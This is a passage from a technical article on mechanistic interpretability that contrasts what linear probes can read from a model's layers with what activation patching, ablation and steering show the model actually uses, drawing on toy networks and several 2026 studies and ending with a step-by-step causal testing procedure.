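The probe establishes only the first claim. To support the second, a researcher needs to run the same kind of probe at every earlier layer, and a different kind of probe may identify a different first layer. Even if layer 20 is the first, an earlier layer may have computed the answer at another position, such as the end of option C, and layer 20 may only have copied it to the colon. The last claim is about what happens after layer 20, so measuring that layer's state cannot settle it.

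*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats the distinction between the information a neural network represents and the information it uses as a basic principle for research. It cites earlier findings that models encode linguistic properties their task doesn't require, and that a probe's accuracy doesn't necessarily reflect how much a property matters to the model's behaviour.

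The ridge study includes one measurement aimed at the third claim. Chang and colleagues apply their estimator to each layer's update, hₗ − hₗ₋₁, as well as to its state, and call the update's score incremental information gain. For GPT-2 Small on the arithmetic task, this gain was highest in the middle layers. But an update can also score high when attention copies a finished answer from elsewhere or when the layer repeats information already in the state.

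### Two small networks

A hypothetical network shows how repetition can create a misleading peak. The label is −1 or +1, and the state has two coordinates. Layer 1 writes the label into the first coordinate, layer 2 copies it into the second, and layer 3 erases the copy. The output depends only on the first coordinate.

Suppose a decoder sees each coordinate with independent noise of standard deviation 1. Its accuracy at identifying the label is 84% after layer 1, peaks at 92% after layer 2 and returns to 84% after layer 3. Without noise, a probe could read the label perfectly from the copy alone. Yet changing the copy or deleting layer 2 never changes the output.

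In a second network, the opposite happens. The prompt contains two independent values, a and b, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the answer is their XOR. Layer 1 copies a into the last-token state. Layer 2 fetches b and computes the answer. After layer 1, a probe for the answer does no better than chance, because the answer is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever a is. But flipping a at that point flips the output every time. (In a real transformer, the state would probably also contain faint traces of b, which an ideal observer could use but a simple probe couldn't.)

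### Patching, ablation and steering

Activation patching runs the model on a source input and a target input, replaces the target's state at one layer and position with the source's, and then runs the remaining layers (Huang and Chang, 2025, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*). If the output moves towards the source's output, the difference between the two states affects the prediction.

For the planet question, the source could be the same question with the options reordered so that the answer is A. Suppose patching the colon's state after layer 10 leaves the output at C, but patching it after layer 20 changes the output to A. Then by layer 20, the colon's state contains the information that determines the answer, and later layers no longer read that information from the options.

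Patching the last-token state after the last layer must always succeed, because the model predicts from that state alone. A patching curve for this state therefore shows how far the answer has been settled at that position, so a successful patch at layer 20 doesn't show that layer 20 computed the answer. To test what a single layer contributes, a researcher can patch only that layer's update and leave the rest of the state unchanged.

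Ablation removes something instead of replacing it. The removal can be a whole layer, as in the pruning experiments, or a single direction in the state. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, use the second kind:

h ← h − α(h · v)v

Here v is a unit vector, h · v is the component of the state h along v, and setting α = 1 removes that component completely. If task performance then drops, the model was relying on that component or on something else that removing it disturbed.

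Steering tests whether adding a vector to the hidden state, h ← h + βv, changes the output. A change doesn't show that the model normally uses the direction v.

Removing a direction can affect accuracy much more than steering along it at the same layer. Zhang and colleagues removed one direction at layer 8 of Qwen3-VL-8B, a model for images and text. Accuracy on text questions about coloured objects fell by 75.7 percentage points, while accuracy on a logic task rose by 2.0. Adding the direction, or amplifying what was already there, changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points on any task. One possible reason is that the model uses differences between tokens along this direction, and adding the same vector to every token doesn't change those differences. Another is that the model was already using the signal about as fully as it could.

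### How later layers compensate

An intervention on a layer can have no visible effect even when the model uses that layer. If a network stores the answer in two places and its output layer can use either, ablating one copy doesn't change the output, though ablating both would make the network fail. Later layers can also compensate for an ablation. In experiments described by Hu and colleagues, researchers ablated attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block, and later components partly made up for the loss. The amount of this self-repair varied across inputs.

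*Stories in Space* (2026) reports that steering a language model at a single layer, with a direction taken from a linear probe, didn't change the model's behaviour. Probes at other layers showed that the steering had an effect where it was applied, but that the effect disappeared within a few layers. When the experimenters steered a range of layers, the effect lasted to the output.

Speech recognisers can undo a push in the same way. In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026) steered Wav2Vec2 on recordings labelled as male, using a direction meant to make its states resemble those for female speakers. At the next layer, the share of these recordings that a probe classified as female rose from 8.09% to 99.87%. By the final layer, the share was about 40% with or without steering. The share of words the system got wrong rose slightly, from 36.76% to 36.88%.

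Interventions can also exaggerate a component's importance. Hu and colleagues draw a comparison with zebra finches, which stop singing at once when one brain region is suddenly silenced but recover after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden loss must therefore partly reflect disruption elsewhere in the brain. Similarly, an ablation can give later layers states unlike any that occurred in training, and the model may then fail for reasons unrelated to the removed information.

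### Counting objects in images

The sharpest contrast between what can be read from a layer and what the model uses comes from a vision transformer rather than a language model. Huang and Chang trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count the black shapes in images containing one to ten of them. The model divides each image into patches and keeps one vector per patch, plus a vector called the CLS token, from which it predicts the count. It reached 100% accuracy on both training and test images.

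Huang and Chang compared pairs of images that differed in the number of objects. In one pair, the first image contained a square and a rectangle, and the second contained only the square. When they copied the square's middle-layer state from the first image into the second, the prediction changed from 1 to 2, although the square was the same in both. The square's state evidently contained some information about the total, yet linear probes could recover the count only weakly from such states. In the final layers, the probes read the count from object patches with over 90% accuracy, but copying those states between images no longer changed the prediction.

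Probe accuracy for the CLS token reached about 90% by the middle layers, but patching the token flipped the prediction only in the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest that attention was still writing new signals from the image patches into the CLS token, which would overwrite a transplanted count. The same could happen to the last-token state of a language model. If a probe can read the answer from the final colon after layer 15, but layers 16 to 20 are still copying it there from the options, a patch at layer 15 would fail.

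They checked the pattern on 20 image pairs. Two of the results are expected in a standard vision transformer. Only the CLS token feeds the prediction, so after the last layer, object patches can't affect it and patching the CLS token must work. The results from the layers just before are the informative ones. The low probe accuracy in the middle layers may be partly due to the small training set of 750 images, which is fewer than the 768 coordinates in each state.

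With more objects, patching sometimes transferred the full count and sometimes only part of it. Huang and Chang took states from an image of a rectangle and two squares. When they copied the states of both squares into an image of the two squares alone, the prediction rose from 2 to 3. When they copied the rectangle's state into an image of the rectangle alone, the prediction rose from 1 to 2 but never reached 3. The middle-layer states therefore influenced the predicted count but did not reliably carry the correct count, which fits the weak probe results.

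### The best layer to read and the best layer to steer

In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested the common shortcut of steering at the layer where a probe is most accurate. They studied emotion, mainly in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that accepts text, audio and images. They trained linear probes on audio or image inputs and tested them on text. Accuracy was highest at layer 27, the last of the model's 28 layers (numbered from 0).

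For steering, they took the difference between the average states for joyful and neutral samples, removed two components that dominated the whole dataset, and added the result while the model continued 30 neutral prompts. A separate classifier then estimated how likely each continuation was to express joy. As a control, they added random vectors of the same size.

| Layers steered | Change in probability of joy | 95% interval | Change with a random direction |
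|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 | +0.549 | +0.393 to +0.693 | −0.098 |
| 18 | +0.152 | −0.004 to +0.313 | −0.067 |
| 27 | +0.021 | −0.078 to +0.128 | +0.019 |

The joy direction therefore did no better than a random one at the probe's best layer. Wang and colleagues report a 26-fold gap between reading and steering, but this compares four steered layers with one. The difference between single layers is about sevenfold, and the interval for layer 18 includes zero. A larger sweep with 20 prompts and five random seeds supports the contrast, with an effect of +0.194 at layer 18 and almost none in the last three layers.

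The model computes its output entirely from the state at layer 27, the last layer, so the failure of steering there can't mean that the state is unused. Steering tests whether the rest of the model can use a change to the state, and after the last layer almost nothing remains except the step that computes token scores. A vector added there can only shift those scores directly, because there are no later layers to turn "joy" into words that suit the sentence.

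The two curves also agree more than the distance between their peaks suggests. Averaged over three emotions, steering worked best at layer 20, and by that layer the probe had already reached 95% of its maximum accuracy. Choosing the layer where probe accuracy levels off, instead of where it peaks, would have given a good layer for steering. The emotion word typically did not enter the output layer's top 50 candidates until layer 23.

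Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison in two other models that accept text, audio and images. In Phi-4-Multimodal, the probe worked best at layer 25 and steering at layer 15. In MiniCPM-o the order was reversed, with the probe working best at layer 10 and steering at layer 19. Across layers, the correlation between probe accuracy and steering effect was between 0.36 and 0.55 in all three models. The MiniCPM-o result deserves less weight because steering four of its layers together had no detectable effect on joy (+0.022), so the choice of layer 19 as best for steering may mostly reflect noise.

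### A perfect probe at every layer

Zhang and colleagues tested Chameleon-7B, a model trained on both images and text, on two text-only tasks. In one, called navigate, the model has to determine whether following written directions leads back to the starting point. In the other, it has to evaluate Boolean expressions. They computed the direction from the average embedding of image tokens to that of text tokens, then removed the component along that direction from the model's states.

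The effect depended heavily on depth. Removing the component at layer 5 lowered accuracy on navigate by 27.6 points, from 42.0% to 14.4%, and raised accuracy on Boolean expressions by 5.6 points. In a separate run, removing it at layer 20 raised navigate accuracy by only 0.8 points. A linear probe was 100% accurate at all 32 layers, so its accuracy did not distinguish layer 5 from the others.

However, the probe predicted which of the two tasks a prompt belonged to, not the answer. Navigation prompts contain words like "left" and "forward", and Boolean ones contain "True" and "and", so a probe could distinguish the tasks at any layer that preserves vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues point this out. When they limited the probe to the direction they had ablated, its accuracy was still 100% at layer 5 but averaged 68% from layer 16 onwards. The limited probe does roughly locate the causal effect,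 but it couldn't have singled out layer 5 because it also did well in layers 7 to 15.

They then ran a fairer test on navigate prompts alone, using a probe to predict whether the walker ended up ahead of or behind the start. At layer 5 the probe was right 84.2% of the time, compared with 67% for always guessing the more common answer. In another multimodal model, Emu3, the same kind of probe reached 90.4%, while the model itself answered only 12% to 18% of the navigate questions correctly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Emu3 has the information but fails to use it. That may be right, but the probe did best at the earliest layer, which suggests it was adding up the directions from the words of the prompt.

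The ablation result also has a weakness. Navigate is a yes-or-no task, so a model that had only lost track of the walker should still be right about half the time. Chameleon scored below that even before the ablation, and about 14% afterwards. The ablation must have disturbed how the model answers, and perhaps its spatial reasoning too. Accuracy on Boolean expressions didn't suffer, so the damage wasn't general.

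Qwen3-VL-8B is the closest match to the second small network. The direction whose removal did such damage at layer 8 separated navigation prompts from Boolean ones with only 54.0% accuracy, compared with an average of 82.5% for random directions. Ranking directions by how well they separate the two tasks, as a way to find the important ones, would have put this one near the bottom.

### Where reading and steering agree

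Bourrel and colleagues found that in HuBERT, a speech recogniser, layers with more accurate probes for age also tended to be better places to steer. The rank correlation was 0.64, and the best layers were 13 for probing and 12 for steering. In Whisper, with sex or gender as the property, the correlation was practically zero, and the best layers were 9 for probing and 23 for steering. The steering effects in HuBERT were small, though. In a follow-up run, steering lowered the word error rate for teenage speakers by 0.44 points, when the gap between them and speakers in their forties was 9.87 points.

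Text diffusion models give a stronger case for agreement. These models start from masked or corrupted text and refine all positions in parallel over many steps, instead of writing from left to right. *Steering Without Breaking* (Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah, 2026) compared two of them, SEDD and MDLM, which have GPT-2's 12-layer architecture and the same training data as each other but different training objectives. The paper measured how accurately a linear probe read the sentiment of film reviews, and how much steering could change the share of generated texts that were positive.

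| Layers (numbered from 0) | SEDD probe accuracy (%) | SEDD swing (points) | MDLM probe accuracy (%) | MDLM swing (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–7 | 78.6–81.3 | 38.8 | 82.7–84.0 | 74.2 |
| 8–10 | 81.8–82.4 | 90.8 | 84.0–84.7 | 62.1 |

In SEDD, the later layers were better for both reading and steering. In MDLM, they were slightly better for reading but worse for steering, and the swing fell further, to 59.8 points, for layers 9 to 11. Zhou and colleagues attribute the MDLM result to the number of layers left to amplify the change. But SEDD has just as many layers after each window, so this can't be the whole explanation. They think the training objective determines whether the same layers are best for reading and steering, which is plausible, but two small models are too few to establish a rule.

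Zhou and colleagues also see signs of a mismatch in LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, because its most distinctive internal features for sentiment appeared at layer 14, while steering was strongest at layer 26. By probe accuracy, though, LLaDA looks more like SEDD, since the probe scored 98.0% at layer 26, within 0.1 points of its maximum.

Apart from the example in *Stories in Space*, all these comparisons involve models that process images or audio, or that generate text by diffusion. They show that the best layer for reading can differ from the best layer for intervening, but we can't infer from them how often this happens in left-to-right, text-only models such as those in the ridge study.

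### Attention at the ridge

Chang and colleagues support their account of the ridge partly with attention weights. They define "signal tokens" as the tokens a model needs to solve the task, such as the correct option in an ECQA question. Attention to that option peaked at layer 17 in Qwen 2.5 0.5B (average weight 0.246) and layer 21 in Llama 3.1 8B (0.128), and was much lower in the last layer. Chang and colleagues match these peaks to the peaks in estimated information.

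This is correlational evidence, because Chang and colleagues observed the attention weights without changing them. A high weight also doesn't guarantee a large contribution to the state, since attention multiplies each weight by a transformed version of the token's vector. A weight of 0.25 on a transformed vector of length 0.1 adds less than a weight of 0.05 on one of length 10.

It would also help to know how much attention the wrong options received. ECQA questions have five options, and attention weights can't add up to more than 1, so the options can't all have received a weight of 0.246 in Qwen. The correct option must have received more than at least one of the others. In Llama, all five could have received a weight of 0.128, in which case the peak would show only that layer 21 attends to answer options.

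The pattern is weaker in GPT-2 Small, the model with the most detailed accuracy results. On the arithmetic task, its attention to the signal numbers peaked at layer 10 and fell only from 0.076 to 0.057 by the last layer, whereas the information estimate halved in the last layer alone.

Chang and colleagues nevertheless group the attention analysis with two other analyses as causal evidence for the ridge. One is residual scaling, which does intervene on a trained model. The other varies the depth of GPT-2 Small on the family-relations task. The information estimate rose through the last layer with 8 layers, had a shallow peak with 9, and had a clear peak followed by a fall with all 12. Varying depth also changes the model, but fine-tuning adapts whichever layer comes last to produce the output. The comparison therefore shows that the model needs enough layers for the estimate to fall late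 in the network, but not that the peak layer of the 12-layer model computes the answer.

To test the attention analysis causally, a researcher could set Qwen's attention from the last position to the correct option to zero in layers 15 to 19 and check whether the model still answers correctly. As a control, the researcher could block attention to a wrong option in the same layers. If only the first change reduces accuracy, the model depends on information that attention moves from the correct option to the last position in those layers.

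### From a curve to a causal test

An information curve can make this kind of experiment cheaper by narrowing down the layers to test. The following procedure uses it that way:

1. **Nominate layers.** Compute the curve, then choose the peak, the layer where the curve starts to level off, and the layer with the steepest rise. Add a layer with a low estimate, because a layer like the first one in the XOR network would otherwise escape notice.
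2. **Patch between matched prompts.** Pair each prompt used for the curve with one that has the same length and format but a different answer. Patch the whole last-token state at each nominated layer to see whether the answer has arrived, then patch only the layer's update to see whether that layer supplied it. If the attention update matters, patch the positions it draws on to find out whether it copied a finished answer.
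3. **Ablate what the probe reads.** Fit the probe on separate prompts, then remove its direction from the states for the original ones. Measure the probability of the correct answer and the share of valid answers as well as accuracy, so that a broken answer format doesn't pass for lost knowledge.
4. **Compare with random directions.** Use at least 19, and scale each removal to the same size as the real one. If the probe's direction were no different from the others, it would have the largest effect of all 20 only 5% of the time.
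5. **Test neighbouring layers.** Repeat the interventions one and two layers to either side, then on groups of adjacent layers. If a group has an effect that none of its members has alone, the model probably holds the information redundantly or repairs the damage from a single change.

The scaling in the fourth step matters because a random direction usually accounts for very little of a state, on average 1/4,096 of its squared length when the state has 4,096 coordinates. Removing such a direction hardly changes anything, so almost any meaningful direction would look special by comparison. Zhang and colleagues applied this scaling for Chameleon. Removing their direction from layers 0 to 7 reduced performance on navigate by 15.2 points more than on Boolean expressions. For 20 random directions scaled to the same size, the average difference was −1.9 points, and none came close to 15.2.

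GPT-2 Small has only 12 layers, so the full test could be run at every layer on the ridge study's arithmetic task. If patching the updates of layers 10 and 11 changed the answer far more than patching those of layers 8 and 9, the ridge would mark layers that help produce the answer. If patching had its largest effect at layer 8 or earlier, the ridge would mark layers where the answer is easy to detect after most of the computation is done.
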